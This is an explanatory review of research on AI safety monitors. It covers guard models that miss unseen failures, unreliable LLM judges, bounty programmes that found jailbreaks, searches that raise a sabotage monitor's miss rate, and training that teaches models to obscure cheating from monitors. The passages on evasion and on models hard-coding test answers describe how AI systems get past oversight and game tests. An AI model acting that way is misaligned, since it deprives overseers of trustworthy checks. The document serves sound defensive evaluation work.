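To test whether a monitor can recognise a new kind of harm, researchers need to know what it was trained on. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that existing guard models were trained on such large safety datasets that it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Developers would also soon add any such failure to the training data of the next models. For their benchmark, MOOD, the researchers therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted dataset that leaves out seven known kinds of failure.

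The training set has about 85,000 conversations. The researchers took prompts from a public dataset, had a language model write responses with a chosen degree of harmfulness, and used another model's harm ratings to label each conversation safe or unsafe. They then had an LLM judge search samples of this data for the excluded failures. The judge usually reported them in less than 1% of the sampled conversations, and most of those reports were wrong.

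Each monitor's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of harmless conversations from the same source as the training data. The table shows how much harm a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, caught at that threshold.

| Type of conversation | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Unsafe conversations like those in training | 90.8% |
| Attempts to control the user's actions | 82.7% |
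| Extreme sycophancy, which reinforces whatever the user believes | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% |
| Scheming, in which the AI suspects a test and hides its long-term plans | 37.1% |
| Hidden tool use, such as secretly sending out user data | 2.8% |
| False claims that a missing or failed tool worked | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% |

The monitor's average catch rate on the seven unseen failures is 31%, about a third of its rate on familiar ones. In the last two rows, it flagged dangerous conversations less often than ordinary harmless ones, so it must have rated them as especially safe. Feng and colleagues suggest that the monitor had learned to treat tool calls as safe because tools always worked in the training conversations. The base model had presumably read about software vulnerabilities and deception before this training, but that did not help the monitor catch these failures.

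These guard models were trained on much narrower data than commercial ones, so 31% is not an estimate of how a commercial guard model would do. To test whether more varied data would help, the researchers trained a guard model on the original data plus six of the seven failures, and tested it on the remaining one. They compared it with six separate models, each trained on one extra failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. With a smaller Gemma model, the single model caught 70% of scheming, compared with 36% for the separate models, and 23% of hidden tool use, compared with 8%. It did slightly worse than the separate models on jailbreaks, sycophancy and false claims about tools. The comparison favours the separate models, because each could raise its own 1% of false alarms. Even so, variety helped much more with some failures than with others, and the single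 model caught only 0.3% of the insecure code.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

Feng and colleagues tried adding a different kind of detector, which measures how much a conversation differs from the training data and needs no examples of danger. Two of the several versions they tested worked well.

The first uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

1. Train a language model to predict safe conversations from the training set, one token at a time.
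2. Run it on a new conversation and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next.
3. Average −ln p over all N tokens and take the exponential: perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p).

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Unusual text has a higher perplexity. But averaging over a long conversation can hide a few strange tokens, as it did with the linear probe in the Gemini work.

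The other detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations are from those of safe training conversations:

1. Run the guard model on the safe training conversations and record its final-layer activations at the last token of each.
2. Calculate the mean μ of these activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much they vary and which of them vary together.
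3. For a new conversation with activations x, calculate D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

For a single activation, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several activations, D also accounts for the correlations between them. If two activations nearly always rise together, a conversation in which one is high and the other low gets a large D, even if neither value is unusual on its own.

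The researchers added the unfamiliarity score, multiplied by a weight λ, to the guard model's score. They used the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they never tuned λ on the seven unseen failures. They also reset the threshold to keep false alarms on familiar harmless conversations at 1%. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share caught.

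| Unseen failure | Perplexity added | Mahalanobis added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | +14.8 | +18.4 | +23.7 |
| Scheming | +8.6 | +10.6 | +14.3 |
| Extreme sycophancy | +8.7 | +3.9 | +10.0 |
| Controlling the user | +5.4 | +5.1 | +7.0 |
| Insecure code | +0.1 | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| False claims about tools | −0.5 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| Hidden tool use | −2.7 | +5.7 | −0.6 |

The paper summarises this as a rise in average recall from 39% to 45%. Those averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, of which each monitor caught about 91%. On the seven unseen failures alone, recall rose from 31% to 39%. Most of that gain came from failures the guard model already caught fairly often, and hardly any came from the three it almost always missed.

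Training five guard models and using the highest of their five scores did not help, because their scores were so similar. In another model family, Qwen2.5, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors had about the same average recall (36.7%) as one with 32 billion parameters and no detectors (36.0%). But adding both detectors to the largest Gemma model raised average recall by only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect they trained that model with unsuitable settings.

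### False alarms on harmless but unusual input

Unfamiliar conversations can be harmless, but the 1% limit on false alarms applied only to familiar ones. To measure false alarms on unfamiliar conversations, the researchers machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% with perplexity added, 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance added, and 97.8% with both.

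Suppose 1% of a company's harmless traffic looks as unfamiliar to the monitor as Swahili did here. With both detectors, the false positive rate would be 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 97.8%, or about 2%, roughly double the rate of the guard model alone. The company could instead lower the guard model's threshold until it flagged 2% of harmless conversations. In Feng and colleagues' tests, that raised the guard model's average recall to 44.1%, nearly as high as with both detectors at 1%. The extra detectors would therefore add little unless the company could reduce their false alarms.

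Developers can reduce false alarms on known kinds of harmless conversation by adding a few examples to the detector's data. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's data cut the share of such conversations it flagged from 98.4% to 7.6%, with no loss in average recall. A developer could keep adding unusual harmless conversations as reviewers find them. However, 7.6% is still far above 1%, and each addition might also make dangerous conversations of the same kind look familiar to the detector, which the experiment did not test.

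The benefit also shrinks when the limit on false alarms is stricter. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding both detectors raised average recall only from 33.7% to 35.5%.

### Specialised detectors and general language models

If narrow training leaves gaps, a general-purpose language model with a simple instruction might do better than a specialised detector. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared five commercial or open-source detectors with six general models in early 2025. They told the general models to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 330 harmful prompts and 330 harmless ones, plus more than 5,000 jailbreak versions of these prompts.

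| System | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmful jailbreaks caught | Plain harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general) | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 (general) | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

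(The paper's main table seems to have the headings of the first two columns swapped. Its breakdown by type of harm matches the order shown here.)

All six general models ranked above all five detectors on a score that gives half its weight to avoiding false alarms. GPT-4 came first, but it had produced the first draft of the labels, which may have helped it. The best specialised system, NeMo, was GPT-3.5, a general model, with an elaborate prompt.

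The near-zero scores for LLM Guard and Prompt Guard on plain requests are weak evidence of overfitting, because their developers built them to detect attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. LLM Guard comes from ProtectAI, which also made the classifier that scored zero in the GuardNet study. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a filter in real use has to handle every kind of threat. That is a good reason not to rely on such tools alone, but it doesn't show that they detect attacks poorly.

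Better evidence comes from attacks that such detectors are supposed to catch. LLM Guard did well on several sophisticated jailbreaks but caught none of the requests in base64, a standard way of encoding text. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post about the same experiments, reports that most of the specialised systems flagged anything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. These systems had learned to recognise the template instead of whether the request was harmful.

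BELLS-O, the successor to this benchmark, has more mixed results. On plain harmful requests, the best specialised guard models now match the best general ones and are usually several times faster. On jailbreaks, general models still do better overall. GPT-5.2 caught about 90% of harmful jailbreaks and flagged 16% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. Lakera Guard caught 95% but flagged 82% of the harmless ones. A company that wants to know about any attempted jailbreak would not consider those flags false alarms.

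The ranking reverses for prompt injection. The specialised detector PIGuard caught 92% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while the best general model caught 69%. The general models may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers asked them to look for harm, not injected instructions. The injection prompts also came from public datasets, so the specialised detectors may have benefited from seeing some of them in training.

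The accuracy of general models also depends on their prompts. Waibl and colleagues gave them all the same one-line prompt, but longer prompts lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on plain requests by 4 to 8 points and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 10. When the researchers turned requests into ASCII art, in which typed characters form large letters, the median general model caught 10% of the harmful ones. The only two monitors that caught more than half were specialised detectors, and they also flagged most of the harmless ASCII art.

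## How reliable are the LLM judges that supply the labels?

Developers often use an LLM judge to label transcripts, because people label slowly and automatic checks, like those in Storf and colleagues' sandboxes, cover few kinds of harm. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, tuning can select a monitor that makes the same mistakes.

Suppose developers have 10,000 transcripts, 1,000 dangerous and 9,000 harmless. Their judge labels the harmless ones correctly but mislabels 200 of the dangerous ones as harmless, perhaps because the agent gives a plausible excuse for what it did. Monitor A catches 95% of the dangerous transcripts, including 190 of those 200. Monitor B catches 95% of the 800 dangerous transcripts that the judge labels correctly and none of the 200 it mislabels. Each monitor also wrongly flags 90 harmless transcripts.

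| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate by the judge's labels | 95% (760 of 800) | 95% (760 of 800) |
| False positive rate by the judge's labels | 3.0% (280 of 9,200) | 1.0% (90 of 9,200) |
| True catch rate | 95% | 76% |
| True false positive rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Monitor A catches 190 more dangerous transcripts than monitor B, but the judge labels them safe, so they count as false alarms. B then seems to catch just as much with a third of the false alarms, so the developers keep it, even though it misses 24% of dangerous transcripts and A misses 5%. B would also score better on a secret test set labelled by the same judge.

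Random mistakes do less harm. If the judge had missed 200 dangerous transcripts at random, a monitor that caught 76% of all dangerous transcripts would also catch about 76% of the ones labelled dangerous, and the developers would see that A was better. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) measured a similar difference in a classifier that sorts questions by topic. Changing 20% of the training labels to random topics lowered its accuracy by 3.4 points, while changing the same share to the topic most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a simpler classifier trained on the same labels showed the same pattern.

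LLM judges also decide which examples stay in a dataset. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a training set for guard models. Its developers dropped any example labelled unsafe if a panel of LLM judges did not recognise it as unsafe. In the example above, the same filter would delete the 200 difficult transcripts. A and B would then tie, and the developers would have no reason to prefer the better one.

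In *Protect* (2025), an LLM "teacher" reviewed the guardrail's original training labels and changed about 21% of them, mostly from harmful to harmless. *Protect* treats these changes as corrections, and many probably were. But any mistakes among them would be the kind that favours monitor B.

### Judges and writing style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether the style of a response affects a judge's verdict. They took 100 responses that people had already labelled, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. A person who had not seen the original labels then labelled the rewritten versions and agreed with the originals at least 99% of the time. Four open-source judges were less consistent, especially with stories:

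| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, story | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

There were only 50 harmful responses, so the rise in the HarmBench classifier's miss rate from 0.12 to 0.36 means it missed 18 instead of 6. That increase is too large to put down to chance, but WildGuard's rise from one miss to six is less certain. The first three judges also raised fewer false alarms on stories, so part of the change is that they became more lenient. A separate threshold for stories might undo some of it, but the HarmBench classifier's overall accuracy also fell, from 0.83 to 0.75.

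A developer who used one of these three judges to label role-play conversations would get too many "harmless" labels, and a monitor tuned on them could learn to miss harm in fiction. When Eiras and colleagues instead added text designed to mislead the judges, one judge labelled every harmful response harmless. They recommend that developers test their judges more widely and state more clearly which kinds of text the judges are suited to. The restyling test needs only about a hundred labelled cases, so a company could run it on its own judge.

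### Are judges no better than a coin flip?

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, reached a much harsher conclusion about the judges used to decide whether a jailbreak has worked. They sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, either directly or using one of four attacks. They then collected human ratings of 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and counted 3 or more as harmful. They rated 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for the rest. When they checked 90 of the hired labellers' ratings, they agreed with 95% of them.

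They then compared the ratings with the verdicts of four judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3. The judges' average accuracy was little better than chance (the paper gives both 57% and 53%). For the judge JailJudge, on responses from Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so changing its threshold would not have helped much. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama's responses to direct requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. A judge checked on one model's responses may therefore do worse on another's.

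These figures measure accuracy mainly on difficult responses, so they don't show that judges are nearly useless in general. The researchers first ran another judge, StrongREJECT, on everything the attacks produced, and collected human ratings only for the responses it flagged. They filtered the responses because most attempts end in an obvious refusal, and paying people to read thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. But filtering also removed the cases that judges find easy. Suppose attacks produce 10,000 responses, of which 8,000 are obvious refusals. A judge that gets all the refusals right and guesses on the other 2,000 is 90% accurate overall, but only 50% accurate on the difficult ones. On the unfiltered responses in *Know Thy Judge*, Llama Guard 3 was 92% accurate and the HarmBench classifier 83%, though those responses also differed in other ways.

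Medical researchers call a similar problem partial verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to get a definitive examination than those who test negative. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, explains that leaving out the unexamined patients makes a test look better at finding disease and worse at recognising healthy people. In the jailbreak study, a different judge selected the responses for human review, but the bias probably runs in the same direction if judges tend to agree. The study would then overstate how often judges raise false alarms and understate how much harm they miss. Harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed never reached a human reader, and mistakes of that kind led the developers to choose monitor B.

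The human ratings show that StrongREJECT's verdicts were poor in this setting. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of harm. The raters counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A company that cares about practical danger might label some responses differently.

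### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its responses as harmful. This favours attacks that make many attempts, because each response is another chance for a false alarm. One such attack, Best-of-N, made up to 10,000 attempts per request. To correct for this, Schwinn and colleagues multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. A reported success rate of 90% with a precision of 30% becomes 27%. In the paper's main illustration, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Schwinn and colleagues also suggest collecting several flagged responses to each request before concluding that an attack has worked.

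Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but does not add back the harm that the judge missed. In the example with monitors A and B, everything the judge labels dangerous really is dangerous, so its precision is 100%. It reports danger in 8% of transcripts, and the correction leaves that figure at 8%, although the true rate is 10%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978 that accounts for both kinds of mistake:

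true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the judge labels dangerous, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it labels harmless. In the example, sensitivity is 0.8 and specificity is 1, so the formula gives (0.08 + 1 − 1) / (0.8 + 1 − 1) = 0.10, the true rate.

Developers have to estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from cases that people have labelled. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that reports a rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labelled cases give a 95% confidence interval narrower than 0.1. Estimating the rate of a rare danger takes far more labelled cases. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is dangerous and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If people labelled 2,500 harmless transcripts, the estimate of specificity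 would still have a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. The corrected rate would then typically be off by about 0.25 percentage points, which is 25 times the true rate of 0.01%.

The formula also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in the human-labelled sample as in the rest of the data. That is doubtful if the judge's accuracy varies between models and attacks as much as Schwinn and colleagues found. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two systems using one shared sample can be unreliable if the judge is more accurate on one than on the other. It recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each system.

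By the judge's labels, monitor A has 280 false alarms and monitor B has 90. Human readers would find that 190 of A's flagged real danger and that all of B's were false. If the developers corrected both monitors by the same average amount, they would credit B with catches it never made. They should instead have people read the transcripts on which each monitor disagrees with the judge. Checking the supposed false alarms would take at most 370 readings and would show that A is better. It would not find danger that both monitors and the judge miss, so the developers would also need to read a random sample of the transcripts that none of them flagged.

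### Panels of judges

Another common remedy is to ask several judges and use the majority verdict. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that on some of the 100 requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously about the responses and were usually wrong. On responses that all the other judges had got wrong, the accuracy of three of the judges fell from 51–59% to 17–30%. If their mistakes had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same.

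Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. If n judges make mistakes with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In their main panel of ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, ρ was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. Larger models made fewer mistakes on general questions but shared more of them. On 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.60 and were worth about 1.4 judges. They agreed with the reference labels 71% of the time on average. Three independent judges of that quality would reach about 80% by majority vote, but these three reached only 68%.

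Shared mistakes can also come from the reference labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that gets the case right will appear to make the same mistake. On a general benchmark, the three large models agreed with the labels about 92% of the time, and their apparent mistakes had a correlation of 0.56. If 4% of the labels were wrong, judges of that accuracy would show a correlation of about 0.4 even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation in their main panel of ten judges, but those judges made many more mistakes of their own, so wrong labels mattered less.

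Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine LLM judges from seven model families against more reliable labels, the majority opinion of 100 people on each case. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges. At the observed rate, a developer who treats unanimous labels as certain would mislabel about one in eleven of the unanimous cases. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than majority verdicts overall, which were right only 72% of the time.

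Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure the mistakes that judges share and to choose a voting rule. The choice of rule may not matter much in practice, because this led them to a plain majority vote on all eight factuality datasets they tried. Their statistical advice, which is easier to apply, is to count ten verdicts on one transcript as one observation. In up to 28% of their comparisons, treating every verdict as separate evidence made a difference between two systems look statistically significant when it was not.

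Schwinn and colleagues offer two new datasets as remedies. JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses on which at most one judge agreed with the human rating, so it is a useful test for a new judge. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests, out of 100, on which judges were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. It may help researchers compare attacks, but it would be a poor basis for tuning a monitor, because leaving out requests that are hard to judge has much the same effect as deleting the 200 difficult transcripts.

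### Does the judge follow the company's policy?

A judge can also read a transcript correctly but apply the wrong definition of danger. A company might want its monitor to flag things that most chatbots allow, or allow things that most refuse, and it would normally write this into the judge's instructions. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges follow such instructions. The researchers started with an ordinary safety policy and 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean that people had already labelled by topic and severity. They then wrote two altered versions of the policy. One treated everything about self-harm as safe and everything about sex as unsafe. The other treated any mention of a listed topic as unsafe, even a request for help resources.

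The new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. They were also about as accurate with no policy as with the ordinary one, which suggests that they mostly relied on what they had learned in training. However, they could follow unusual rules in other settings. When the researchers declared only ball sports unsafe, most judges correctly labelled more than 95% of a set of texts about sports and other subjects.

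Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found judges much more responsive to a change of policy. They gave four small judges transcripts of AI agents and switched from a strict policy to a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, nearly all of them correctly from unsafe to safe. The choice of transcripts probably explains some of the difference from Alloula and colleagues' result. In Weng and colleagues' main sample, half the cases were chosen because their human labels differed under strict and lenient standards, compared with about 10% of the full benchmark, so a judge that followed the policy perfectly would change many verdicts. The lenient policy also covered the same risks as the strict one, so no judge had to treat as safe a whole topic that it had been trained to treat as dangerous.

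Rewording the policy without changing its meaning also altered up to 9.1% of the same judges' verdicts, beyond the changes from rerunning the same prompt. Moving the exceptions to the start of the policy had the largest effect for three of the four judges. Rewording altered the verdicts of a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, no more than rerunning the prompt did. A developer who rewords a judge's instructions between rounds of tuning could therefore change a monitor's score without changing the monitor. Weng and colleagues propose publishing a "Judge Card" that reports a judge's stability alongside its accuracy. Keeping the judge's prompt fixed during tuning would also help, although any mistakes caused by the original wording would remain.

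Alloula and colleagues found that judges followed a new policy more readily when it did not mention safety. When asked to answer with category 1 or 2 instead of "unsafe" or "safe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, but the extra changes were not always correct. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judges' accuracy on safe cases and their accuracy on unsafe cases. Guessing would score 50%.

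| Cases and policy | "Safe" or "unsafe" | "1" or "2" |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, changed topics | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Requests, any mention unsafe | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Requests with responses, changed topics | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Requests with responses, any mention unsafe | 68.4% | 49.4% |

Neutral labels greatly improved the judges' performance in the first row but reduced it to chance level in the last. Developers who want to use neutral labels should first check the judges' results against human labels made under the new policy.

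Judges made better use of facts than of new rules. On 194 English requests that contained slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, and irrelevant explanations did little harm. Alloula and colleagues recommend supplying such explanations when a judge must handle new terms. For a company with an unusual policy, they recommend choosing a judge that changes its verdicts when the policy changes. Accuracy on ordinary safety benchmarks is no guide to that choice, because the judges that agreed best with human labels did not consistently adapt best.

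## What changes when something searches for the monitor's mistakes?

A test set measures how often a monitor misses on average, over a fixed collection of attacks. Someone who wants to get past the monitor tries something, sees whether it worked, and tries again, rather than picking attacks from that collection at random. If each try independently has a 1% chance of getting past the monitor, the probability that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

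Real tries are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, so the true figure could be much lower or higher than 63%. Suppose one attacker in a hundred knows an approach that always works and the others have no chance. The average miss rate is still 1%, but only 1% of attackers ever succeed, however often they try. If attackers instead learned from failure, and each failed try raised the next one's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, the probability of at least one success in 100 tries would be 99.8%. If a company suspended people at their fifth alarm, and the suspension stopped them, the 63% would fall to 4.9%.

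A search can also find weaknesses that hardly affect the average miss rate. Suppose a monitor always misses one kind of attack, which makes up 1 in 100,000 of the cases from which a test set is drawn. A set of 7,500 cases has only a 7% chance of including one. The weakness adds just 0.001 percentage points to the true miss rate, but an attacker who finds it gets through every time. This is a form of distribution shift in which the attacker chooses the new distribution after the developers have finished the monitor.

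Pressure on a monitor can come from people who look for its mistakes on purpose, or from training. If developers reward a model for lower suspicion scores, training reinforces whatever lowers them, even if nobody wants to deceive the monitor.

### Thousands of hours of red-teaming

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To test a prototype, the company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 submissions got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The most successful ones mainly exploited the automated grading, not the classifiers. But the prototype refused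 about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical.

An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95% of a set of synthetic jailbreaks, compared with 14% without classifiers. The bounty hunters spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype but did not target this version, so the 95% is an average over fixed cases. The improved version also covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the new method to the prototype's wider range of topics, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

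In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system with these classifiers for a week. This time, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. That one jailbreak, among more than 300,000 chat interactions, would barely change an average miss rate, but it was enough to get answers to every question. Participants had an advantage over real attackers, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have made participants try harder.

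Cunningham and colleagues ran similar bounty programmes on four later systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
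| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the last system, which Anthropic built for production, during an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. But its lead over the others is uncertain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounties partway through the series.

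The refusal rate is now low, at 0.05%. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 2025 system's 0.38%. Compared with the first system in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two systems in between refused even less.

A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak doesn't show that none exists. No bounty hunter found one for the third system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

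### How hard did the testers search?

Developers often test a new monitor on attacks that people devised against an older one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did this with probes and other monitors that save compute by reusing the main model's computation. About 2,500 of their harmful test prompts came from red-teaming of the Constitutional Classifiers prototype, in which attackers targeted different classifiers on a different model and had no access to the new monitors. The researchers therefore advise adaptive red-teaming, in which attackers target the monitor itself and adjust to its responses, before anyone relies on the scores. Probes might do relatively worse in such a test, partly because they are built into the model under attack.

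They give the same warning about chains of monitors. On the fixed test set, a first stage that used little compute followed by a classifier that used much more sometimes scored slightly better than the classifier alone, because the first stage removed more false alarms than real attacks. This gain might disappear if attackers found the first stage easier to fool. The bounty results for Anthropic's production system partly address this concern, since that system's first stage is a probe and people attacked the whole system directly, but they don't show how well a probe would do by itself.

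Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, measured how a monitor's miss rate depends on the effort testers put into finding attacks it misses. They took a monitor that OpenAI had formerly used in production, running on GPT-5.4, and tested it on AI agents that sabotaged cloud-infrastructure tasks. They varied only how the attacks were produced. With two existing prompts, the monitor missed at most 0.5% of successful attacks. When the researchers searched harder, using three other methods, the miss rate rose to 6.4%, 20.8% and 23.0%. Their search had limited success for several weeks, so a team with less time might have reported 0.5% and called the monitor robust.

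The researchers developed their attacks on other monitors, without using the GPT-5.4 monitor, but the attacks also worked on GPT-5.4. The attacks showed signs of overfitting to the monitors used in development. With the third method, the miss rate on GPT-5.4 peaked before the search ended, while on one of the development monitors it kept rising.

These percentages don't measure how often the monitor would miss real sabotage. The attacks were artificial, and in some the agent's reasoning mentioned a "side task" missing from the instructions shown to the monitor, a clue that a real saboteur might not leave. On the other hand, an agent that really misbehaved might try much less hard to hide it than the agent did in the strongest attacks. Griffin and colleagues argue that anyone who reports a miss rate should explain why the test attacks are a good guide to what an agent would do in use, and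 they regard this as an unsolved problem.

### Training that rewards lower suspicion scores

Developers may want to penalise a model during training whenever a monitor finds its output suspicious. The model might then misbehave less, but it also avoids the penalty if it misbehaves in ways the monitor misses. Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues report in *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* that training against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can lead the model to obscure dangerous reasoning, even on tasks it wasn't trained on.

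To check for this, developers could keep a second monitor out of training and use it only as a test. In experiments from July 2026, researchers tested whether such a monitor stays reliable. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems where it could cheat by hard-coding the expected answers. The model earned a reward for passing the test, minus a penalty that grew with one monitor's suspicion score. Four of the six monitors came from a weaker and a stronger language model, each of which read either the model's output alone or its reasoning as well. The other two were probes. In each penalised run, the researchers trained against one monitor and kept the other five out of training.

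They distinguished between evading a monitor and degrading it. A model evades a monitor if its cheating looks less suspicious than before, so that more of it falls below the old threshold. It degrades a monitor if the monitor becomes worse at telling cheating from honest code. The researchers measured degradation with a quantity called d′:

d′ = (average score for cheating − average score for honest code) / standard deviation of the scores

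If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A d′ of 0 therefore gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

In one run, training against the weaker language model also degraded a monitor not used in training, the stronger model reading both reasoning and output. Its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, which corresponds to a fall in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.81. The probes and the weaker monitors could no longer separate cheating from honest code. The stronger monitor still rated the cheating as suspicious, but it also rated honest code as more suspicious than before, because the trained model now wrote both in the same odd style.

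This was an extreme case, and the average effect depended on which monitor the researchers trained against:

| Training against | Average effect on other monitors |
|---|---|
| A probe | All the language-model monitors became clearly worse |
| The weaker language model | The probes became worse |
| The stronger language model | Most monitors became better at spotting cheating |
| No monitor | Most became slightly worse |

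The last row shows that some of the decline has nothing to do with the penalty. The model's output changes as it learns to cheat, which is a distribution shift for every monitor. The researchers subtracted this decline when estimating the penalty's effect. Training rarely fooled the stronger language model. The researchers concluded that a company that trains against one type of monitor and tests with another will often be fine, but should measure the risk.

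The researchers had strong reservations about the details. They did only a few dozen training runs, with one starting model and one kind of task, and many of the error bars were wide. They advise against putting much confidence in the result for any particular pair of monitors, and they could not have predicted the direction of the effects between probes and language models.

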